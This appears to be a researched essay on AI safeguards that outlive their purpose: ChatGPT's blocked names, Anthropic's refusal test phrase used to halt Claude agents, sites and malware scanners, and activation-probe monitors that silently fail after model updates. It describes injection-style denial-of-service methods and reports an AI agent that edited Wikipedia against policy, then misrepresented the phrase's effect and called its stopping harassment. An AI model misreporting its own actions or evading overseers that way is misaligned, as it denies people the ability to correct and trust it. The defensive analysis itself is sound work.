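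Google may have tried something like this and found that it didn't work well enough. Outsiders can't tell because, as The New York Times observed, Google never let users judge its improvements. When Alciné learned in 2023 that the problem was still not fully solved, he was dismayed and said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I." The block protects people like him from the insult, but it also hides whether Google's systems have become any better at recognizing them.

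### Names that ended ChatGPT's replies

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the app couldn't produce the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would start answering a question about him, then erase the text and show "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, had the same effect. Users soon found the same problem with the names of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; David Faber, a television news anchor; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer.

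The filter was almost certainly separate from the language model. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Willison (2024), writing under the same title, also stressed that only the consumer apps had the problem. If OpenAI had trained the models to avoid them, the names would probably have caused some trouble in the API too.

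The way the replies broke off is further evidence of a separate filter. A model that has learned to avoid a subject usually declines briefly and in varying words. ChatGPT gave the same error each time, often partway through a good answer. It also failed when 404 Media's reporter asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, as expected if a program was checking the model's output. It did discuss "David de Rothschild", a banking family member whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild, so the filter seems to have been matching a string of letters and not a person.

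Some people suspected that a rare token caused the error. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a few that hardly appeared in a model's training data can make it behave bizarrely. Commenters in the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* considered this explanation and gave good reasons to reject it. "David" and "Mayer" are both common on the internet, and the known cases of such tokens had not produced this error message.

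### Who was on the list, and why

Hood's name was probably the first to be blocked. In early 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. He threatened to sue, and that April OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By the middle of the year, Ars Technica had found that the chatbot could not handle his name. Turley had also complained in April that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. He never sued, and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him.

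Scorza's case looks different. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* notes that he had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data on him. An engineer can't delete one person's record from a language model as they could from a database, so blocking his name may have been the closest OpenAI could quickly come to deletion.

A seventh name had emerged by spring 2025. In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, the cartoonist Ted Rall reported that ChatGPT would not discuss him. He blamed his 2023 Wall Street Journal article, headlined "ChatGPT Libeled Me. Can I Sue?", and sees the block as revenge on a critic. It seems more likely that someone at OpenAI read the headline and took it as a legal threat.

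The evidence that a complaint led to the block is strong for Hood, fairly good for Turley, Scorza and Rall, and weak for the others. Zittrain says that he made no request and doesn't know why he was on the list, and nobody has found a complaint from Faber. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name caused no error when Ars Technica tried it. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of claiming to know the reason for the blocks when it was only speculating like everyone else. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter dated from the Hood settlement and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. Edwards is probably right about where the filter came from, but that doesn't explain why each name was on it.

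OpenAI said little, at first only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) adds that the tool had flagged it for privacy protection. If a tool can put names on the list by mistake, some may be there without anyone having decided to block them, which would leave nobody who could later explain the decision.

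OpenAI had unblocked the name "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024, about a week after the first posts on Reddit. This seems to be the only documented unblocking.

| Name | Known complaint | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| David Mayer | None | Released by 3 December 2024 |
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false bribery claim | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a false harassment claim | Blocked, April 2025 |
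| Guido Scorza | Wrote about using privacy law to have his data deleted | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Faber | None | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Ted Rall | Wrote that ChatGPT had libeled him | Blocked, about April 2025 |

The most recent test with a known date comes from MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, which asked ChatGPT about Turley repeatedly in April 2025 and got the same error every time. The group has an interest in showing that OpenAI censors conservatives, but anyone with an account could have repeated the test, and the result agrees with earlier ones. There appears to be no published test from the past year and a half. OpenAI has since put newer models behind ChatGPT, but this doesn't show whether the list was removed, because a filter outside the model can stay in place when the model changes.

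Even people on the list of blocked names had trouble keeping track of it. In mid-December, Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that ChatGPT reportedly still wouldn't say Mayer's name, about two weeks after OpenAI had unblocked it. Rall made the same mistake the following spring.

### What the name filter cost

A filter that matches the letters of a name affects everyone who shares it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Nobody has established which David Mayer the filter was meant to protect, if any. One candidate was a theater historian in Manchester who died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used the historian's name as an alias, and for years the historian's travel plans were thwarted and his bank transactions frozen. His daughter told The New York Times that he would almost have enjoyed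 the ChatGPT affair, because it would have vindicated his efforts to deal with the confusion.

The filter also let outsiders stop ChatGPT without any technical skill, using a blocked name they could find in the newspapers. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a math equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, and a user who hadn't spotted the name would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website's owner could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by putting a blocked name on it, much as a certain test phrase can halt Anthropic's Claude.

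The filter could also block correct information about the people it was supposed to help. OpenAI had presumably added Rall's name to prevent false statements about him. In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, Rall describes trying to get around the block by asking who had won the Robert F. Kennedy award for cartoons in 1995. He had won it himself, but ChatGPT named Jeff MacNelly, who never won that award. It also gave Rall's 2000 award to somebody else. The model might have made these mistakes without the filter, but the filter would have cut off any reply containing Rall's name, so only a wrong answer could reach the user.

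The filter also offered little protection outside the app. The API could still produce the names, along with any false stories the models had not unlearned. A filter in ChatGPT would not have affected Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and which Turley says repeated the invented harassment claim in 2023.

The break-even calculation helps show that the rule was too broad. A false accusation of a crime can do enormous harm, so *h* is large, and *p* is also large when someone asks "Who is Brian Hood?" of a model that has already invented a prison sentence for him. Blocking that answer was reasonable in April 2023. But the chance that the model will invent a crime is tiny when a teacher pastes in a class list or a user asks for a summary of an article that mentions Turley. OpenAI applied one rule to all of these cases, probably because matching a name is simpler than working out what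 a user wants with it. A narrower filter could have allowed the name when it was already in the user's text and checked only for new claims about the person. That filter would have been harder to build and would have missed some false claims.

### Why such blocks stay

A block like this takes little work to add. Google needed only to suppress one label, while a real repair meant collecting more varied photos, retraining the system and testing it. Techdirt suggests that hard-coding names may be the least costly way for an AI company to avoid nuisance legal threats, but that this approach can't last as the threats multiply.

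The blocks affect many people, but most of them lose very little. Someone who can't find last summer's gorilla photos by searching will probably scroll until they turn up. The New York Times found one complaint about Apple's version, from an iPhone user who wrote on a support forum in 2019 that the software "can't find monkeys in photos on my device". That gives a company little reason to reopen a painful subject. Turley, whose loss was larger, expects executives to have little motive to undo a block unless they face liability for it. He thinks erasing people is simply the default when the system makes an expensive mistake, which he finds more disturbing than a conspiracy would be.

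Whoever removes a block takes on a different kind of risk. Mitchell said that "it only takes one mistake to have massive social ramifications." If Google restored the gorilla label and it worked, a few people would be mildly pleased. If it failed once, the press would report that Google had repeated its mistake after a public apology and years of supposed improvement, and someone would have to explain why they had turned the label back on.

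Suppose Google gains only a tenth of the benefit of a correct label, through slightly happier customers, but suffers all the harm from a wrong one. Its break-even error rate then drops from one in 100,000 to about one in a million. The manager who has to approve the change gains almost nothing from it and could lose their career if blamed for an error, so almost no error rate is low enough for them. A block can therefore stay in place long after it stops being worthwhile for users, even if everyone involved is sensible and well-meaning.

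Zittrain, whose own name was among those ChatGPT blocked, had made a similar criticism of Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask search engines to remove links about them. *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer* cites his view that it is a poor answer to a real problem, because the incentives are "clearly lopsided" in favor of removal.

A block also limits the evidence that could justify removing it. Google Photos lets users report wrong labels, but nobody can report a mistake in a label that the app never shows. Google could still test the gorilla label by running it without displaying it and having staff check the results on photos that people had agreed to share. Showing that the error rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labels without a single mistake. This would be expensive, and at best it would let Google restore a search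 that hardly anyone had asked for.

OpenAI's unblocking of "David Mayer" fits this account quite well. For about a week the block was the subject of jokes, news stories and conspiracy theories about the Rothschilds, so OpenAI unusually had a reason to remove it. No David Mayer was known to have complained about ChatGPT, so removing it carried little risk. OpenAI called the entry a mistake, which may have been true, and in that case it had no reason to hesitate. The same news stories also listed Hood and Turley, who had complained, but OpenAI left their names blocked.

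## A test phrase that stopped Claude

Anthropic deliberately published a way to stop Claude, whereas OpenAI never meant the blocked names to let strangers stop ChatGPT. Anthropic's developer documentation included a fixed phrase, a string of characters too long to type by accident, that made Claude end its reply with a refusal. The phrase was a sensible tool for testing, but by early 2026 people were using it to keep Claude off websites and to halt other people's agents. Anthropic had reportedly disabled it by May.

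### Why developers needed it

Applications built on Claude often stream replies, displaying them piece by piece as the model writes. Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic has also run classifiers, filters that look for violations of its policies and can cut a reply off partway. The developer's software then receives a partial answer and a code that gives the stop reason as "refusal". In the older version of its documentation, whose sample code uses a model from August 2025, Anthropic warned that refusals would come without a message for the user, so developers had to write their own. Developers also had to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, or Claude would keep refusing.

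This is hard to test, because ordinary requests don't set off the classifiers. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that the phrase produced a refusal every time, so developers didn't have to write a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules.

Antivirus software has had a similar test trigger for decades. EICAR, a European antivirus research institute, offers a harmless 68-character program that prints a line of text, and antivirus companies have agreed to treat it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing a scanner with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

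They also agreed that the file must start with those 68 characters and contain nothing else except blank space, up to a total of 128 characters. A scanner that follows this definition will ignore the same characters in the middle of a manual or a web page.

Claude's phrase had no such limit. Anthropic told developers to use it "as your prompt", which suggests a message containing nothing else, but the phrase also worked inside longer texts. In January 2026 the security researcher Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that you could apparently stop Claude by giving it a link to the phrase's documentation page and asking what it was.

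### Text from strangers

The phrase would have been safe if developers had supplied all of Claude's input, since a developer who sent it would get the refusal they wanted. But products built on Claude also read web pages, documents, support tickets and error logs, many written by people the developer has never met, and the phrase caused the same refusal when it appeared in that text.

A hook can become unsafe in this way without anyone changing it, once the product around it starts to read untrusted text. Claude's phrase was probably unsafe in some products from the day Anthropic published it, because programmers were already using Claude in 2025 to read code and web pages by other people. Computer makers have made a related mistake by shipping machines with cryptographic keys meant only for testing.

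The effect could also last. A language model doesn't remember a conversation, so the application stores the earlier messages and resends them with each new one. Once the phrase was in that history, Claude refused every later request. Frichette points out that a single poisoned message could keep a service down until someone found and deleted it. In a group chat, one participant could stop Claude for everyone.

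A refusal could also cause a safety check to be skipped. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, gives the example of a system that asks a model to assess a document or source code. If the text contains the phrase, the model may stop before running any checks, and the record can look like that of a completed assessment. A program that counts "no problems reported" as a pass has then failed open. Olejnik recommends marking such a case "assessment incomplete" and trying again with a method that doesn't use a language model.

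Frichette considers this an "integration risk" for developers to manage, not a vulnerability in Claude. That seems too generous to Anthropic. Developers did need to handle refusals properly, but asking each of them to filter out the phrase was much less efficient than having Anthropic change how the phrase worked.

### A blog, a Wikipedia bot and malware

The blogger Aphyr was getting a lot of spam written by language models and added the phrase to every page of the blog. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, the app paused the chat and showed a message that safety filters had flagged the chat. The defence was crude because it didn't affect other companies' models and also blocked people who only wanted a summary of a post. One commenter complained that publicizing the trick would prompt somebody to release a tool for removing the phrase.

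The best-documented case happened on Wikipedia in March 2026. An AI agent built on Claude, with the username TomWikiAssist, had been creating articles on subjects such as long-term forecasting, although Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new articles from scratch. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers flagged the agent's writing on 6 March, and it soon admitted to being an AI. An editor then used the test phrase on it. The agent went quiet, and another editor blocked the account.

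*The Refusal String Attack*, a post on TomWikiAssist's blog, describes what this looked like to the agent's operator. The phrase was on the account's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages, and each scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an error. The logs did show violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something wrong. The operator removed Wikipedia from the agent's goals, but the runs kept failing, probably because the phrase was already in the saved history. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the history and changed the software to replace the phrase before it reached the model.

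A language model wrote this account, so the details could be wrong, but The Wikipedian's reporting supports the main point. When an editor tried the phrase again several days later, nothing happened. Public records of the code showed that the operator had changed it in between. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) claimed that the phrase didn't affect its responses and left out that it had worked the first time. The agent also complained on its talk page that the editor's use of the phrase was harassment.

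The editors had good reason to want the agent stopped, and the phrase did stop it for a few days. But it was a poor emergency stop because the operator could filter it out. Wikipedia finally stopped the posts by blocking the agent from editing its own talk page. That worked better because Wikipedia enforces the block on its own servers, where the operator can't change it.

There is much less evidence that the phrase was used in malware. Security teams now often ask a language model to read suspicious code, and Moratti expected that someone would put the phrase in a malicious program to stop the model from reading it. Frichette later listed the technique as "seen in the wild", with a reference to "Vibe reversing" malware but no details. The claim is plausible because the technique would have been easy to try, but it doesn't show how often anyone used it or whether it helped any malware avoid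 detection.

### How Anthropic removed it

Frichette's page now carries a warning that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched the behaviour and the phrase no longer works. Moratti described the problem in January, so the repair may have taken up to four months.

Anthropic could perhaps have kept the hook and made it safer. A commenter in the forum thread *Blocking Claude* suggested that Claude respond to the phrase only in a prompt and ignore it in text fetched with its tools. This would have protected the Wikipedia agent, but many applications paste strangers' documents into the prompt. A stricter rule, like EICAR's, would have made the phrase work only when it was the entire conversation. Better still, Anthropic could have replaced the phrase with a separate setting in the developer's request, as one of Aphyr's commenters seemed to have in mind. Text from a web page can't change that setting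 unless the developer's software is badly written.

The current version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, has sample code for Opus 5.5 and no longer contains the phrase. It doesn't mention that the phrase is gone or give another way to trigger a refusal for testing. It has a section for developers who built their refusal handling when the feature first came out. They are the people most likely to have used the phrase, but the section doesn't mention it.

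The new page is better in other ways. Refusals now come with a category, such as "cyber", and Anthropic recommends sending a refused request to another Claude model. It also warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a monitor that only counts errors will miss it. That advice might have saved the Wikipedia agent's operator some of those twelve hours. Refusals still continue until the application resets the conversation, so any other trigger can have the same lasting effect.

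Anthropic had good reason to disable the phrase before announcing the change, and a long deprecation period would have been a mistake. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice before shutting down its old moderation filter, but the same notice here would have left the phrase open to misuse for those six months. Anthropic could still have added a sentence to the documentation afterwards, when the information was no longer useful to attackers.

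Without that sentence, a developer whose automated test sends the phrase and expects a refusal will see the test fail and may waste time looking for a bug. They can instead write an imitation refusal and feed it to their own software. This covers most of the phrase's uses, but it won't reveal a change in the format of Anthropic's real refusals.

The phrase no longer keeps Claude away from websites whose owners relied on it. Their pages look the same as before, so unless the owners read about the change, they will find out only by asking Claude about one of their pages.

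### The filters left behind

Other developers had meanwhile built filters to protect their software from the phrase. One was in Clawdbot, a personal assistant program later renamed OpenClaw. A log on Traces shows an AI agent examining the code. Before Clawdbot sent a user's message to Anthropic, it altered the phrase so that it wouldn't work and marked it as redacted. It didn't alter messages to other companies' models or check earlier parts of the conversation.

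TomWikiAssist reports submitting another filter to NanoClaw, the software it runs on. This one is on by default and checks the results of web searches and page fetches. The two filters cover different routes, so a product that reads both users' messages and web pages would have needed something like both.

If the phrase no longer works, these filters serve no purpose. But their owners have little reason to remove them, because they use few resources and rarely cause problems. The main burden falls on later programmers, who will find what looks like a security measure and have to work out whether it still matters.

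The log from Clawdbot shows how easy it is to get this wrong. The user had pasted only the beginning of the phrase, so the agent could still reply. It suggested that Clawdbot's developers might be "cargo-culting a rumor", meaning that they had copied a precaution without knowing whether the danger was real. The danger was real, since Anthropic had documented the phrase. Today the filter is probably pointless, though its code could look exactly the same.

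Clawdbot's test of the filter is weak evidence that the filter works. It sends the beginning of the phrase followed by random characters and checks that the model answers "ok". The real phrase has a fixed ending, so if Claude responded only to the complete phrase, the test would have passed even with the filter switched off. Now that Anthropic has disabled the phrase, the test should pass whatever the filter does, and a programmer could easily mistake a pass for proof that the filter works.

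A developer can check whether the filter is still needed by turning it off in a test copy of the product and sending the complete phrase to every Claude model the product uses. This is far easier than testing most old safeguards, because the trigger is known and harmless. Normal answers from all the models would be good evidence that the filter is obsolete. But only Anthropic can confirm that the phrase is permanently retired, so a cautious developer might reasonably keep the filter until it does, with a code comment explaining the filter's purpose.

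The software that handles refusals should stay in any case. In June 2026, after Anthropic had reportedly disabled the phrase, *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described malware that got the same result by triggering models' real safety filters. A filter that looks for one fixed phrase can't catch this, but a scanner is still protected if it treats every refusal as an unfinished check and passes the file to a person or a conventional malware detector.

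## Safety monitors that go stale when the model is updated

The leftover filters against Claude's test phrase look for one fixed string, so a developer can easily check whether they are still needed. Some newer monitors look for patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. Updating the model changes those numbers, so the monitor can go stale without any sign.

### How a probe reads a model

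A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer computes lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. In Mistral 7B, a small open model, each list contains 4,096 numbers. Activations carry information about the prompt's meaning, so requests for help with a crime tend to produce different activations from requests for help with homework.

An activation monitor uses such differences to detect something its developer cares about. The usual kind is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

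*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the activations. The developer finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. The monitor raises an alarm when the score *s* reaches a threshold *T*. Developers often set *T* so that only about 1% of harmless prompts trigger the alarm.

Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already computes and can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. Bakker and Louizos (2026) note in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that developers already use probes against misuse in models open to the public.

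A frozen probe keeps its weights and threshold when the model changes, so it works only if the activations keep their meaning. Suppose a model had two activations, and the probe added them and raised an alarm if the sum was 5 or more. The table gives the probe's scores for six prompts before and after two invented updates. The first update lowers the first activation by 3, and the second update reverses the sign of the second activation.

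| Prompt | Activations before | Score before | Score after first update | Score after second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful | (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | (4, 2) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful | (3, 4) | 7 | 4 | −1 |

The probe originally catches all three harmful prompts. After either update it catches none, though it still scores every prompt and lets the harmless ones through. After the first update, the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, so a threshold of 2 would catch all three. After the second, the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them. But the model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, so a new probe that subtracted the second activation would recover the old scores exactly.

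*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a result in a real model that is similar to the first case. The model's harmful replies drifted across a frozen probe's boundary until the probe flagged none of them. But the developers were training the model against that probe, so ordinary updates may do less damage.

### How much accuracy an update costs

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tested frozen probes on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Four monitors were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that are unsafe rather than just unsafe-sounding.

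Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing or processing its numbers less precisely. The other seven used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model's weights. Duan trained one add-on for following instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal information, and tested each in two forms, kept separate from the weights and merged into them. For the seventh update, Duan trained a safety add-on on an already quantized model, a method known as QLoRA.

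Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUC below 0.70 as a failure. The study used probes at six depths in the models, for a total of 2,520 before-and-after comparisons.

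| Update | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is meant to change behaviour, also changed the activations.

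Results varied just as widely between monitors, with big drops in 57% of the comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and only 8% for unsafe prompts. The personal-information probes were already the weakest, with a median AUC of 0.85, so a smaller decline was enough to make them fail. Some of the fine-tuning also changed how the models handle personal information, which may have disturbed the activations those probes use. But training the models to refuse unsafe requests had little effect on the unsafe-prompt monitor, so an operator can't tell from an update's purpose which monitors it will damage.

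Duan could partly predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictor used facts such as the kind of update, the probe's depth and its original accuracy, and needed no new labels. Its ranking of comparisons from an unseen family of updates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real losses (1 would be perfect), against 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. On an unseen model it barely beat the averages, at 0.67 against 0.64. Building such a predictor requires measuring the damage from many earlier updates. That could be worthwhile for a company with hundreds of monitors to check, but a company with three would do better to test them directly.

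The study is limited to two small models, and one of the four monitors used artificial examples written from templates. The 2,520 comparisons are also far from independent, since many involve nearly identical probes on the same model.

### When the ranking survives but the alarm doesn't

AUC also doesn't account for the threshold that determines whether a probe raises an alarm. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and tested them in 18 comparisons, using 16 updates that developers had released. None of the probes went stale by Duan's criteria, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

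False alarms rose most when Mistral 7B's chat version replaced its base model. They went from 1.0% of harmless prompts to 15.1%, even though the AUC fell by only 0.006. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

On the next version of the Mistral chat model, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, while its AUC slipped from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms dropped by about 95%, so an operator who watched only the number of complaints would have thought the monitor had improved.

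These results may overstate the usual damage. Seven of the ten rises came from comparing a base model with its chat version while feeding both raw text, which few products would do. The single case of lost detection shows that a nearly unchanged AUC doesn't guarantee that an alarm still works, but it can't show how common such cases are.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap even though the model had not been updated. One monitor predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. It had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 real cases. AUC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless examples, whereas a strict alarm threshold depends on the few harmless examples with the highest scores. Gao treats the result as provisional because the minimum set in advance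 was 40 real cases, though two more could hardly have changed the result.

It's less clear why Duan found so many big drops and Shire and Kim found none. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves, and the median drop in AUC was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. They say they can't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that they used the layer where each probe had worked best on the old model, while Duan counted all six depths equally. In Shire and Kim's data, AUC fell further at other layers.

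### Cheap repairs and retraining

Duan prefers to repair monitors by realignment. An engineer runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and feeds the mapped activations to the old probe. Of 216 tested combinations of monitor, update and depth, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111.

Duan used a lenient definition of repair: a probe had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. Realignment did much better than that. The personal-information probes started at 0.855 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and the harmful-request probes ended slightly above where they began. In a separate check of 42 cases, retrained probes regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Realignment therefore seems about as good as retraining at restoring the ranking, at least on these two models.

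Realignment is less effective at restoring a probe's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map in 27 comparisons, nine of which used their own fine-tuned models. The false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every comparison with one method and in 13 with the other. An engineer who realigns a probe should therefore expect to set a new alarm threshold as well.

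Setting a new threshold takes the least work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and chose the threshold that 1% of them reached. This brought the false alarm rate, averaged over repeated random splits of the data, to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine comparisons where they tried it. A new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the detection rate was 35% with the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

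The number of stored prompts determines how confident an engineer can be about the false-alarm rate. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold just above the highest score among *m* harmless examples. The chance that more than a share *α* of all harmless cases would exceed it is (1 − *α*)ᵐ. Gao uses this to show that the engineer needs at least 59 independent examples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. For a rate of 1%, the same formula gives 299. A threshold this high may catch very few harmful cases, so an engineer would want many more examples and a lower threshold.

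Full retraining is often easier than it sounds. A prompt that a person has labeled harmful remains harmful whichever model reads it, so the developer can run the old examples through the new model and train a fresh probe on the results. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026), which describes a set of privacy probes, recommends retraining after fine-tuning because it takes so little compute. Retraining is harder when the monitor predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it is about to give a wrong answer, because the new model will get different questions wrong and some of the old labels will no longer be correct.

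Bakker and Louizos propose making probes last longer by giving them the angles between a prompt's activations and those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, instead of the activations themselves. Of the two invented updates above, only the second would leave all of these angles unchanged. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models, their probes held up better than ordinary ones. The probes often worked on different models too, but not always, so even a portable monitor needs a test on each new model. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a probe for predicting correct math answers that was trained on a different model scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while one trained on GPT-OSS 20B itself scored about 0.79.

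### Upgrading the parts of a robot

The same problem arises in robots when developers replace a skill with a newer version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of upgrading a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. One system never upgraded, another installed every new version immediately, and a third checked each version first. The researchers deliberately put faults in 24 of the 42 candidate versions.

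The first check was whether a new version still fitted the robot's software, permissions and recovery procedures. The new version then ran in a test environment and after that in "shadow" mode, where it received the same inputs as the version in use but couldn't move the arm. Monitoring continued after installation, and the system could go back to the previous version.

| After six rounds, average of 15 runs | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Checked upgrades |
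|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation here is a newly installed version that leads to unsafe behaviour. The spread between runs suggests that nine of the fifteen unchecked runs ended with an unsafe version installed.

In Qin and colleagues' experiments, checked upgrades gained an average of 1.9 points over no upgrades, while unchecked ones gained 7.4. These averages suggest that checking removed most of the benefit of upgrading, although the paper says it preserved most of it. The runs varied so much that the true size of the loss is uncertain. Checking would still be worthwhile for most robots that work near people.

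The safety result, a score of zero, is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed both the faults and the checks. Even so, the first round of screening missed a quarter of the faulty versions, which later stages had to catch. Shadow mode caught 40% of the problems found before installation. The study was also done entirely in simulation, where returning an arm to a safe position is much easier than in a real workshop.

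An upgrade can disable a safeguard without breaking any rule. In one example, a new grasping skill uses 40% more force, still within the limit, and skips an optional alignment check that the robot's recovery procedure relied on. The new version succeeds more often, but the robot is worse at handling failures.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that revise their own skills or ways of learning. Luo and colleagues argue that a gain carries forward only if it stays useful after later changes in behaviour or hardware, and give the example of a fix that stops working once someone replaces the gripper. The same is true of evidence that a safeguard works. A test of an emergency recovery procedure is evidence about the robot as it was that day, so after a revision someone has to check whether the result still applies. For a robot that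 revises itself every night, an annual safety review would be nearly useless. Repeating every test every night may be too expensive, but engineers can at least record what each safeguard depends on and repeat the tests that a revision affects. Waiting for a failure and then restoring the old software is a bad alternative because, as Luo and colleagues point out, this doesn't repair a damaged object.

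### Filters that read text

A filter that reads the prompt or the reply doesn't depend on the model's activations, so a company can replace the model without retraining the filter. However, such a filter can't detect anything the model hasn't written down. A filter on replies also still needs to be tested with the new model, which may phrase its replies differently.

Text filters become outdated for other reasons. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter with a fixed definition of harm will be too permissive about new risks and too strict about legitimate work in a particular organization. For example, sharing a client's insurance details with a colleague may be fine in one office and a breach in another.

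Their system leaves the filter unchanged and adds a memory of rules drawn from users' reports of mistakes. It relies on a general rule only when enough evidence supports it. Suppose it scores each rule by a cautious estimate that the rule's true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. If every accuracy was equally likely at the start, a rule confirmed by one case scores only 0.22, while a rule with twenty confirmations and no contradictions scores 0.87. In simulated use, the system outperformed the fixed filter even when 20% of the reports were wrong. However, it learns only from mistakes people report. Users have good reason to report a filter that blocks their work, but someone whose harmful request got through probably won't report it.

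### When to repair, replace or switch off a monitor

Before releasing an updated model, an operator should run stored prompts through it and compare the monitor's alarm rates with those for the old model. The prompts must include harmful ones, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would pass a test containing only harmless prompts. Operators can't rely on the monitor's own confidence to reveal a failure. Shire and Kim cite an experiment in which simulated drift reduced a toxicity classifier's accuracy to chance while its confidence stayed high.

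If harmful prompts still score well above harmless ones, a new threshold is probably enough. If the two groups' scores now overlap, the operator should retrain the probe, or realign it when labels are hard to get. Realignment needs activations from both models, so the operator should not delete the old one too soon. If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, an ordinary probe's weights won't work with it, and the operator must replace the probe. If a new probe also does badly, the operator needs a compensating control, such as a text filter or human review, and should keep the old model running until that control is ready.

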